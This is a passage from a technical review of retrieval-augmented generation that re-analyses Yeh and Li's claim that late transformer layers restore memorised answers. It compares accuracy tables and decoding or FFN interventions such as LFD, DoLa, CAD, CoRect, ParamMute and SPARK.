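This contrast exaggerates the benefit for hard questions, because if a model answers the same questions twice, some failures will become successes and some successes will become failures even if nothing useful has changed. Comparing whole datasets avoids this problem, so the next table combines the easy and hard questions, weighted by their numbers, and shows accuracy without a document and with a relevant one. It assumes that the published percentages hold for all 200 questions in each dataset.

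| Dataset | Gemma | Llama4 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 75.0% → 84.1% | 79.0% → 84.1% | 79.5% → 87.8% |
| NQ | 58.5% → 72.5% | 59.0% → 76.9% | 60.5% → 80.1% |
| PopQA | 33.0% → 77.3% | 46.5% → 85.5% | 76.0% → 91.3% |
| StrategyQA | 77.5% → 66.3% | 70.0% → 64.0% | 70.0% → 72.6% |

On factual questions, retrieval helped most where the models could answer the fewest questions without it. Gemma gained 44 points on PopQA, where it could answer a third of the questions alone, and 9 points on TriviaQA, where it could answer three quarters. If "helps" means the gain from retrieval, this is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

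The argument is stronger when applied to the failures that remain. Models still fail between 19% and 38% of the hard factual questions with a relevant document in the prompt. Yeh and Li break down these failures for Gemma and Llama4, and most are wrong answers rather than refusals. On NQ, for example, Gemma answered 29.0% of its hard questions wrongly and declined to answer 8.9%.

If the final layers restored memorised content, many of these wrong answers should match the ones the model gave without a document. Yeh and Li don't report how often they match, but they already have both sets of answers, so checking would take little work.

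Comparing the three models gives the late-layer explanation little support, as there is no sign that a stronger return of the hidden states towards the no-document states goes with worse answers. Qwen's return furthest on every dataset, so if the explanation were right, Qwen would use documents worst on hard questions. But it has the highest accuracy on NQ and PopQA, and is within a point of the best on the other two datasets. Three models are too few to rule out a harmful effect, especially as each has its own set of hard questions.

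The samples are small, particularly for TriviaQA. With 41 to 50 questions, the margin of error is roughly 13 to 15 points either way. Yeh and Li seem to have averaged over several documents per question, since some of their percentages are too small to come from one answer per question. For example, Gemma's accuracy on hard TriviaQA questions with distracting documents is 0.7%, but one correct answer in 50 would be 2%. Averaging reduces the noise from the choice of document, but not the noise from the small number of questions.

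### Reversing a yes/no answer

StrategyQA provides the strongest evidence for the argument. Its questions are yes/no, so a model that first answered wrongly can succeed on a second attempt only by reversing its answer. Random guessing would succeed half the time. All three models score below 50% when given a relevant document, which suggests that they are biased towards their first answer.

Refusals account for part of this. Gemma answered 44.3% of its hard StrategyQA questions correctly and 35.4% wrongly, and declined the other 20.3%, so it was right in 56% of the answers it gave. Llama4 declined only 8.5% of its questions and was right in 39% of its answers. The base version of Llama4 hardly ever declined, and it answered 34.1% of the questions correctly. The argument therefore holds for Llama4 but not for Gemma, and Yeh and Li give no breakdown for Qwen.

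However, Llama4 is a weak example for the late-layer claim. Its probe distance fell by only 4% on StrategyQA, the smallest fall for any model and dataset. If the late return caused Llama4 to keep its wrong answers, we would expect a large return here.

Llama4 might also repeat its answer because it repeats a mistake in its reasoning. StrategyQA questions take several steps. Answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires knowing when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, then comparing the two. A document that gives Aristotle's dates counts as relevant, but it wouldn't help a model that went wrong at another step.

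Relevant documents sometimes led Llama4 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. It answered all of the easy StrategyQA questions correctly without a document, but got 17.1% of them wrong after reading a relevant one. If its final layers reliably restored its memorised answers, it would have made fewer of these errors.

### Why relevant documents can produce more errors

Yeh and Li note that tuned models sometimes make more errors with relevant documents than with distracting ones. On hard TriviaQA questions, for example, Gemma answered wrongly 27.8% of the time with a relevant document and 25.1% with a distracting one. Yeh and Li take this as a sign of unresolved competition between weak memory and the document.

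The rest of the breakdown explains this without any competition:

| Document | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| Distracting | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |

Gemma mostly declined to answer when given a distracting document, so it had few chances to be wrong. When it did answer, it was correct 70% of the time with a relevant document and 3% of the time with a distracting one. On StrategyQA, Gemma and Llama4 also made more errors with relevant documents than with distracting ones, and again declined far more often when the document was distracting. On NQ and PopQA, both models made fewer errors with relevant documents.

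The base models are a better guide here because they decline to answer less often. Base Gemma answered 35.6% of the hard TriviaQA questions incorrectly when given a relevant document and 72.4% when given a distracting one.

### Retrieving many documents

To test their advice to retrieve many documents, Yeh and Li gave the models all 20 retrieved documents without filtering. They describe the resulting accuracy as comparable to the accuracy with one relevant document.

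That is a fair description of the results for easy questions. The table averages accuracy over the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

| Documents in the prompt | Easy questions | Hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One relevant | 87% | 62% |
| One relevant, three random | 85% | 59% |
| One relevant, three distracting | 81% | 48% |
| All 20 retrieved | 87% | 53% |

Using all 20 documents leaves average accuracy unchanged on easy questions but lowers it by 9 points on hard ones. Hard-question accuracy fell in ten of the twelve cases. Llama4 dropped from 62.8% to 43.8% on TriviaQA, and Qwen dropped from 81.0% to 58.5% on PopQA. Both exceptions were with Qwen, whose accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.0% on TriviaQA and from 44.0% to 47.9% on StrategyQA. The samples are small, so the individual changes are uncertain (Llama4's drop on TriviaQA is about eight questions), but the overall direction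 is clear.

Some of this loss may come from the retriever. Yeh and Li don't report whether every hard question had a relevant document among its 20. A question without one would lower the accuracy measured with all 20 documents but couldn't be counted in the relevant-only figure. Prompt length may also matter, since 20 chunks of 256 words make about 5,000 words, and Augenstein reports that models are less faithful to long contexts.

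The four-document results avoid both problems, because each prompt contains a relevant document and the total length is the same whether the other three are random or distracting. Three random documents lower scores by 2 or 3 points on both easy and hard questions, while three distracting ones lower them by about 5 points on easy questions and 14 on hard ones. So the larger drop on hard questions comes from the distracting documents, which look as if they might answer the question.

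A plausible reason is that memory helps a model choose between documents. A model that already associates Monterey with Hendrix can recognise the right passage among several about guitars. Without that association, it has to rely on the text alone. This would support Yeh and Li's view that memory filters out noise on easy questions. It also means their advice is weakest for hard questions, which are the main reason to retrieve documents.

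#### Measuring distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a particular passage distracts a particular model. They gave the model a question and an irrelevant passage, and told it to answer from the passage or output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer. The distracting effect of passage `p` on question `q` is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

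`DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)`

A score near 1 means that the model almost certainly tries to answer. The score doesn't show whether the passage misled the model or the model answered from memory against instructions. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it only to rank passages for the same question, where any tendency to answer from memory should affect all their scores similarly.

They then paired passages with the correct source passage for each of their NQ questions and tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With the source passage alone, the models' accuracy ranged from 78.5% to 84.1%. Adding a passage with a score above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and adding one with a score below 0.2 lowered it by 5 points or less. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, still lost about 6 points.

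In one example, the question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The source passage connects the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to say that people wrongly associate the song with it. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

The study also shows why better search doesn't remove the problem. Irrelevant passages that a retriever ranked highly distracted the language model more than those it ranked lower. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. The worst distractors are therefore likely to appear even in a short list, and cutting the list from 20 documents to five would mostly remove the milder ones.

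In the single-document condition, the prompt contains only the relevant passage, so distracting documents can't explain failures there. But that passage can still contain wrong candidate answers. The one about Hendrix, for example, also names Pete Townshend and Keith Moon.

### Documents that don't contain enough

A simpler explanation for the single-document failures is that some relevant documents don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates this problem from a model's failure to use the information it is given. The paper defines a context `C` as sufficient for a question `Q` if some answer to `Q` is plausible given the information in `C`.

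For example, suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. The text "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require the answer in the text to be true, but a text that gives only one step of a longer chain of reasoning doesn't meet it.

Yeh and Li's label for relevant documents is looser because it includes documents that supply only one of the necessary steps. A model given such a document might fail because it lacks the remaining facts, whatever its final layers do. The labels also identify these documents, so reporting accuracy on them separately would help show how many failures come from incomplete documents.

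Joren and colleagues tested five models on 115 difficult questions with hand-labelled contexts. Gemma 2 27B, a predecessor of the Gemma model that Yeh and Li studied, answered 71.4% correctly with sufficient context and 9.6% without it. The other four models answered 78% to 86% correctly with sufficient context. Incomplete documents can therefore account for many failures, but models also fail when the documents contain everything they need.

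Some of these remaining failures come from reasoning. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions built from two to four simpler ones, Gemma 2 answered only 23.3% correctly with sufficient context, compared with 83.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Gemma 2 scored only 27.5% on FreshQA, where the contexts were long web pages, and 64.1% on HotpotQA, which also has multi-step questions. Joren and colleagues attribute the better HotpotQA result to shorter contexts, so length may have hurt Gemma 2 as much as the number of steps.

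Other failures come from errors in the answer key. Among answers graded as wrong despite sufficient context, Joren and colleagues found cases where the source contradicted the dataset's official answer. Such questions will tend to end up in the hard group, because a model that gives the true answer from memory is also marked wrong. The question about *Curse of Oak Island*, with its doubtful official answer of 111 episodes, may be one of these.

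#### A much lower figure for small models

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result on hard questions. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed alone, even though the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Smaller models did worse. Pandey concludes that small models struggle mainly with using documents rather than finding them.

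Amiraz and colleagues found that the same model answered 82.4% of questions correctly when given the source passage. They included questions it could answer without the passage and accepted any reply that contained the right answer, whereas Pandey required an exact match and ran the model at reduced numerical precision. But counting partial and wordy answers as correct would raise Pandey's figure only to about 21%.

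Irrelevant passages probably explain much of the rest. Pandey searched a 2% sample of English Wikipedia and accepted any passage that contained the answer's text, so a passage accepted for the answer "1967" could be about almost anything. Pandey found such a passage for 75.6% of the questions, but the better of two standard retrievers placed one among its top 20 results for only 22.9%. Many of the accepted passages were therefore probably irrelevant to the question. Pandey counts 61% of the 7B model's failures as ignoring the passage and 24% as refusals, but both are reasonable responses to a passage that doesn't support an answer.

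### Weak memory and firm mistakes

The argument also assumes that memory can compete with a document on hard questions, which seems unlikely for obscure facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, when models had to answer before seeing the false statement, Llama 4 Maverick adopted it for 84.6% of obscure subjects but only 53.8% of famous ones. For all five models, the odds of following the document fell by 31% to 40% each time the subject's Wikipedia page views rose about 2.7-fold.

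These models had failed many of the questions in the first round, but giving a wrong answer then didn't make them repeat it later. If retrieved documents override memory of obscure subjects this easily, a pull towards memory in the late layers should do the least damage on the questions where developers most need retrieval.

A model may also fail a question that isn't obscure because it has strongly memorised a false answer, and it could then keep giving that answer even when a retrieved document is correct. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested strongly memorised answers, keeping only those that a model gave consistently across several wordings of a question while rejecting the alternative. They then told the models to answer from a passage alone. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its memorised answer, and GPT-5.2 dropped the most, by about 31 points.

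That drop came from deliberately implausible passages, such as one attributing the grooves on the Martian moon Phobos to a dance party. Some resistance to such a text is sensible, even if it breaks the instruction. The result still shows that firmly memorised facts can interfere even when a model is clearly told to ignore them.

Yeh and Li's hard questions probably include both kinds, along with questions the model declined to answer. Asking each question several times without documents would separate the three groups. If the late return causes failures, they should be concentrated among the questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

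#### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

The argument's first premise, that memory doesn't supply the answer to a hard question, also needs qualifying, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the article, in several wordings and in both directions.

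Gemma3-27B, one of Yeh and Li's models, had stored all but 23% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of rare facts and 99.5% of popular ones, but it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A model has to pass the recall test in both directions, so the recall figures understate how often it would answer a single ordinary question correctly.

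The storage test resembles RAG with the answer removed from the document. A retrieved passage might therefore help a model recall a fact even if the passage doesn't state it. Joren and colleagues found cases that fit this, in which models that had failed without context answered correctly when given insufficient context. On such questions, late layers that draw on memory would help the model answer correctly, and the document would also contribute.

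### When the retriever misses rare facts

All the accuracy figures for relevant documents assume that the retriever has found one, but for rare subjects it often doesn't. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the top 20 retrieved passages contained the answer to a PopQA question. With Contriever, the retriever that Yeh and Li also used, they did for 85.8% of questions about frequently mentioned subjects but only 59.3% of those about rare ones. BM25, an older method that matches words instead of comparing vectors, did better on rare subjects, at 66.8%. Training Contriever on selected synthetic questions about rare subjects raised its figure for them to 75.7%, and GPT-3.5's answers from the retrieved passages also became more accurate.

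*With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that retrievers are also systematically weak on rare subjects, so adding retrieval alone doesn't close the gap. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that systems that retrieve documents for every question often do worse on questions the model could have answered from memory. Some newer systems therefore try to detect rare subjects and retrieve documents only for them.

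By a rough calculation, better retrieval could raise accuracy on rare subjects more than better use of the retrieved documents. Suppose Contriever finds the answer for 59.3% of rare subjects, and Gemma then answers correctly 70.5% of the time, as it did on hard PopQA questions with a relevant document. Gemma almost never answered those questions correctly without a relevant document, so its overall accuracy would be about 42%. A perfect retriever would add about 29 points, while perfect use of every relevant document would add about 17, the most that any change to the late layers could contribute.

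## Do interventions on late layers restore the document's influence?

Several research groups have built methods to stop a model's memory from overriding retrieved documents. These methods also test the claim that late layers restore memorised answers. If the claim is true, correcting late layers should help more than making the same correction in other layers, and most of the wrong answers that disappear should be memorised ones. Higher accuracy alone is weak evidence for the claim, because many changes to a model can raise its benchmark score.

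### Adding a middle layer's prediction

Layer Fused Decoding (LFD), the method that Sun, Xie and colleagues built on their layer measurements, combines the model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer. To choose that layer, LFD calculates an internal knowledge score for each FFN. This is essentially the parametric knowledge score from ReDeEP, so it measures how much an FFN changes the prediction, whatever the source of the change. LFD takes the layer `i` with the lowest score in the upper half of the network, discards tokens that score too low, and adds the log-probabilities of the rest to the final ones:

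`f(t) = log p_i(t) + log p_L(t)`

Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a token needs support from both layers. In the invented example, Lyon leads by 1.5 after layer 3 and Paris leads by 1.5 after layer 4, so fusing the two layers gives a tie. LFD restores the document's answer only if that answer leads at the chosen layer by more than it trails at the final layer.

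In Llama2-7B on NQ, the chosen layers cluster around layer 26, just before the hidden states with and without the answer text start to converge again. The best layer should be there if the late-layer claim is right. The table shows accuracy on NQ, with a randomly chosen layer as a control.

| Model | Plain | Random layer added | Chosen layer added | DoLa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 57.5% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 58.1% |
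| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.5% | 48.6% | 54.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 71.7% |

In every model except DeepSeek, a random layer gives 60% to 90% of the improvement. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging two predictions, which often helps regardless of what either one contains. The choice of layer matters more in DeepSeek, where a random layer lowers accuracy by 4 points. Choosing a layer from the upper half also matters. When Sun, Xie and colleagues chose the lowest-scoring layer from the lower half instead, accuracy barely changed in Llama2, Mistral and Qwen3, and it fell to 38.7% in DeepSeek. But this result would be expected under any explanation, because the output matrix decodes early layers badly.

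The published examples raise a different doubt, about whether the errors that LFD corrects come from memorised facts. Asked which battle won the Texans their independence, Llama2-7B answered "18 minutes", which is how long the battle lasted according to the document. Asked which studio Riot Games had acquired, it answered "Riot Sydney", the studio's name after the purchase. LFD corrected both answers, but the model had picked the wrong phrase from the document each time, and neither mistake looks like a memorised fact.

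LFD's replies in these examples were also full sentences, and the one about Riot Games contained both the old name and the new one. If a reply counts as correct whenever it contains the right name, longer replies have an advantage.

Sun, Xie and colleagues included the gold passage, which is known to contain the answer, in every prompt. The results therefore don't show how LFD performs when the retriever misses the answer. Running LFD without any document would also help show whether the improvement depends on documents. If accuracy rose by the same amount, it would not.

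### Comparing predictions at the output

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), which Chuang and colleagues proposed in 2023 to reduce factual errors, subtracts an earlier layer's prediction where LFD adds one:

`f(t) = log p_L(t) − log p_i(t)`

DoLa amplifies whatever the late layers contribute. If they contribute memorised facts at the document's expense, it should lower accuracy when the document contains the answer. On NQ, DoLa changed accuracy by less than 2 points in three of the four models and lowered it by 15 points in DeepSeek.

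The DeepSeek result fits the prediction, but adding a random layer also hurt this model, so its intermediate predictions may just be hard to decode. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.0% when DoLa subtracted an earlier layer and to 42.9% when LFD added one. The two methods are not exact opposites, because DoLa chooses its earlier layer from the whole network and looks for a prediction that differs from the final one. Still, these results give the late-layer claim little support.

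Context-aware decoding (CAD), a 2024 method from Shi and colleagues, ignores the layers altogether. It runs the model with and without the document and subtracts part of the no-document prediction:

`z(t) = (1 + α) z_doc(t) − α z_none(t)`

In the invented example, the final scores with the document are 3.5 for Lyon and 5.0 for Paris. If the scores without the document are 0 for Lyon and 5.0 for Paris, setting `α` to 0.5 gives new scores of 5.25 for Lyon and 5.0 for Paris. Lyon, the document's answer, now scores higher, although nothing has changed inside the model.

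CAD can recover the document's influence only if some of it survives the last layer. Ma and colleagues tested CAD on NQ-Swap, a version of NQ in which the document gives a substitute answer instead of the true one. In Llama3-8B, CAD raised the share of answers that matched the document from 60.7% to 80.1%. The final layers therefore left enough of the document's information to change many answers, which is strong evidence that they at most outweigh it rather than erase it.

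### Cancelling the FFN outputs that oppose an answer

CoRect, Ma and colleagues' own method, tries to correct the FFNs directly. It first needs to guess which token the document supports. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instruction, then scores each token `v` by how much the full prompt raises its log-probability, averaged over the last `k` layers:

`S(v) = (1/k) Σ [log p_l(v | prompt) − log p_l(v | instruction)]`

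CoRect picks one target `t` from the highest-scoring tokens by combining this score with the attention that the last layer gives to the token's occurrences in the context. The second run leaves out the question as well as the document, so a memorised answer that the question triggers can also get a high `S`. The attention score should exclude most of these answers, unless they also appear in the context.

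For every FFN whose output lowers the target's score, CoRect then adds a correction:

`φ_l = −α (u_l · w_t / ‖w_t‖²) w_t`

With `α` at 1, this removes the FFN's direct effect on the target and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. Suppose the FFN in layer 4 of the invented model caused all of that layer's changes. Cancelling its suppression of Lyon brings Lyon back to 4.0, but Paris still wins with 5.0 because CoRect doesn't cancel the promotion of a rival answer.

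The table shows the percentage of exact matches. A match on NQ-Swap means that the model gave the document's substitute answer.

| Model | NQ, plain | NQ, CAD | NQ, CoRect | NQ-Swap, plain | NQ-Swap, CAD | NQ-Swap, CoRect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3 | 33.5 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
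| Llama2-13B | 44.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

CoRect is the most accurate method on ordinary NQ questions in all four models, while CAD lowers accuracy in three of them, probably because it penalises correct answers that memory also supports. But on NQ-Swap, where the document and memory are most likely to conflict, CAD comes within 5 points of CoRect and slightly beats it in Llama3-8B. CAD therefore achieves most of the improvement on conflicts without changing any layer.

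CoRect's success is also weak evidence about late layers in particular. Its formula applies to every FFN that lowers the target's score, including those in early layers. A random vector would lower the score about half the time, so a negative effect alone is not evidence of overwriting. Ma and colleagues' derivation assumes that later layers pass additions on unchanged. Under that assumption, a correction in layer 3, a correction in layer 30 and an equal increase in the target's final logit would all have the same effect.

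Showing that the location matters would require comparing CoRect with that increase at the output. The paper instead compares CoRect with forcing the model to output the target token, which worked less well and once produced "Ciff Richard" for Cliff Richard. This shows that a gentle push towards the target works better than forcing it, but not where the push has to be applied.

CoRect doesn't help every model. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on six question-answering datasets using F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. CoRect raised the average F1 of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.0 to 60.8 but lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 75.1 to 61.0. The settings may not have suited the larger model, but if CoRect corrected a general fault of late layers, the score should not have fallen this much.

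### Switching off over-active FFNs

ParamMute, from Huang and colleagues, removes whole FFN outputs. They had found more active neurons in certain FFNs when a model's answer conflicted with the document. These FFNs typically lie 60% to 85% of the way through the network, in models as large as Llama3-70B. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues switch off eight of them in Llama3-8B, then fine-tune the model to answer from documents. As well as rewarding the right answer `y`, the training penalises the model unless the document `c` raises the answer's log-probability by at least a margin `γ`:

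`max(0, γ − log P(y | q, c) + log P(y | q))`

Switching these FFNs off helped even without fine-tuning, as it should if they restore memorised answers. On questions where the document was right and the model's memory wrong, the share of answers matching the document rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, and the share matching memory fell from 10.9% to 6.3%. Of all the remedies, this one provides the best evidence that late FFNs help memorised answers override the document. It lacks one control, because Huang and colleagues switched off other sets of FFNs only in models they had also fine-tuned.

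Fine-tuning the model with all its FFNs left on worked about as well as suppressing some of them, and doing both added almost nothing. The model can therefore learn to follow documents with the supposedly harmful FFNs at full strength.

These FFNs do more than store facts. Switching them off cut the fine-tuned model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 63.7% to 9.9%. Huang and colleagues see the lower scores on such tests as a sign that the method suppresses memorised knowledge, but school mathematics mostly needs reasoning. On GPQA, a test of expert science knowledge, the score fell only from 30.6% to 27.9%. This small drop isn't reassuring, because guessing would score about 25%.

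The effect on answers that were already faithful is also unclear, because an appendix first reports that switching off the FFNs made them more probable, then describes the same experiment as making them slightly less probable.

### Gates that depend on the input

A fixed set of switched-off FFNs can't suit every prompt. Sometimes the document is useless and the model should answer from memory. Li, Huang and colleagues add that the FFNs that matter vary from query to query, and that permanent suppression can damage other abilities. Their method, SPARK, therefore gives every FFN a small gate that depends on the vector `x_l` entering it:

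`α_l = 2 · sigmoid(w_l · x_l + b_l)`

The gate multiplies the FFN's output by a value between 0 and 2. It starts at 1, which leaves the output unchanged. Li, Huang and colleagues froze the model and trained only the gates, which add less than 0.01% to its parameters. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. In about half of the training examples, the model's memory was wrong and the document was right. In the others, its memory was right, and the document was a retrieved passage that resembled the question but lacked the answer.

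This tests the overwriting account with unusually few constraints, because training could strengthen or weaken any FFN. If late FFNs were blocking the influence of correct documents, training should have set the gates to weaken those FFNs on prompts with correct documents. The table shows Qwen3-8B's F1 score, averaged over the six datasets.

| Memory | Document | Plain | SPARK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
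| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Right | Lacks the answer | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from answering from memory when the document didn't help. The average score did not change when memory was wrong and the document was right, which is where the problem should occur if the late-layer claim is correct.

One null result can't settle the question. A gate scales an FFN's entire output, so it can't remove just the part that promotes a memorised answer. ParamMute's result also conflicts with this one, though the two studies used different models and prompts. ParamMute's prompt contained only the document and the question, while SPARK's included a warning that the background information might be incorrect.

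Li, Huang and colleagues also trained fixed gates, which could not respond to the input. On three of the datasets, plain Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9, compared with 60.2 with fixed gates and 69.1 with input-dependent ones. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 78.3, 78.3 and 79.2. So training produced no fixed adjustment of the FFNs that helped much. This is partly because half of the training examples reward the model for using its memory, and a fixed setting that suppressed memory would have failed on those.

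Some of the smaller model's gain was unrelated to the source of the answer. Rewarding format but not correctness raised its average to 65.2, and this increase was more than half of the total improvement.

The gates changed most in layers with many neurons that respond differently to the two kinds of conflict, and these layers are mostly late. In Qwen3-1.7B, 61.7% of the neurons in the last ten FFNs responded differently, compared with 0.8% in the first ten. This is good evidence that late FFNs are involved when the document and memory conflict. But the correlation uses only the size of each gate's change, so it can't show whether training turned the late FFNs up or down.

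### Copying is easier to induce than recall

In their steering experiments, Farahani and colleagues found it harder to restore recall than to induce copying, the opposite of what we would expect if the model had a built-in late pull towards memory. Restoring recall took a push ten times as strong as inducing copying did, worked only at the answer's tokens in the document, and made the output much less fluent. In Gemma2-2B, which has 26 layers, restoring recall worked most often at about layer 6, while inducing copying worked best at about layer 12.

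After the intervention, the model attended less to the false answer in the document and more to the subject of the question, and the memorised answer then overtook the false one. These attention measurements suggest that recall returned once the model could no longer read the document's answer properly. This fits the displacement account better than one in which the last layers bring memory back by default.

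The tenfold difference in strength exaggerates the asymmetry, both because the prompt told the models to copy and because the two tests used different documents. The recall test used documents that stated a false fact about the subject, while the copying test used sentences that merely mentioned a name. "Easier" also refers to the strength and position of the intervention, not to how often it succeeded. In the PopQA plots, Gemma2-2B reached 66% for restored recall but only 34% for induced copying, though the paper's text seems to give similar figures for recall before steering.

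The asymmetry suggests that making a model follow its documents more closely is relatively easy. A developer who does this also has to consider what the documents contain.

### Following wrong documents

A method that favours the document will do so even when the document is wrong, and this counts as success on several of the benchmarks above. On NQ-Swap, CoRect improved Llama3-8B's score by making it repeat a planted false answer in about 19 more cases out of every 100. Farahani and colleagues' steering made models copy names from sentences unrelated to the question.

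ParamMute produced the largest change. On the simplest questions in ConFiQA, a benchmark of documents that contradict well-known facts, plain Llama3-8B gave the document's false answer 26.2% of the time and the memorised one 38.5% of the time. With ParamMute, these shares became 81.2% and 3.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of false answers to 78.0%, so the increase comes from training models to trust documents as well as from suppressing FFNs.

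On these figures, ParamMute adds about 6 correct answers per 100 questions when the document is right and memory is wrong, and loses about 35 when the document is false and memory is right. As a rough estimate, it would help overall only if the first case were nearly six times as common as the second. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so the true ratio could be quite different. The first case might be common enough in a collection of checked company documents, but perhaps not in a search of the open web.

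SPARK's training includes cases where the model should ignore the document. SPARK helped with passages that lacked the answer, but the training evidently didn't teach the model to reject false passages. On ConFiQA's multi-step questions, Qwen3-8B gave the document's false answer 30.3% of the time with SPARK, up from 21.3% without it.

### Results on hard queries

Sun, Xie and colleagues (LFD) and Ma and colleagues (CoRect) report accuracy for whole datasets, so their results don't show whether either method helps with hard queries. ParamMute's main benchmark comes close to testing hard queries separately, because it contains only questions for which Llama3-8B gave the same answer in at least three of five attempts without a document, and that answer contradicted a correct document.

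Huang and colleagues selected questions on which plain Llama3-8B had a firm wrong answer in memory. On these questions, the model followed the document 63.4% of the time and repeated its memorised mistake only 10.9% of the time. Roughly a quarter of its answers matched neither source, so memorised answers account for less than a third of the failures. When they checked 50 of ParamMute's remaining errors by hand, 11 were memorised answers and 24 partly matched the correct answer.

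The more consistently the model answered a question without a document, the more often it repeated a memorised answer when given one. If it had given five different answers in five attempts, it did so only 3% of the time. Failures caused by memory are thus concentrated among questions the model consistently gets wrong, as one would expect if memory competes with the document.

SPARK's test with wrong memories and correct documents also covers hard queries, where the average score stayed the same. Neither benchmark tests hard queries on which the model has no stable answer or declines to answer. The model may have no memorised answer to those queries for a late-layer intervention to suppress.
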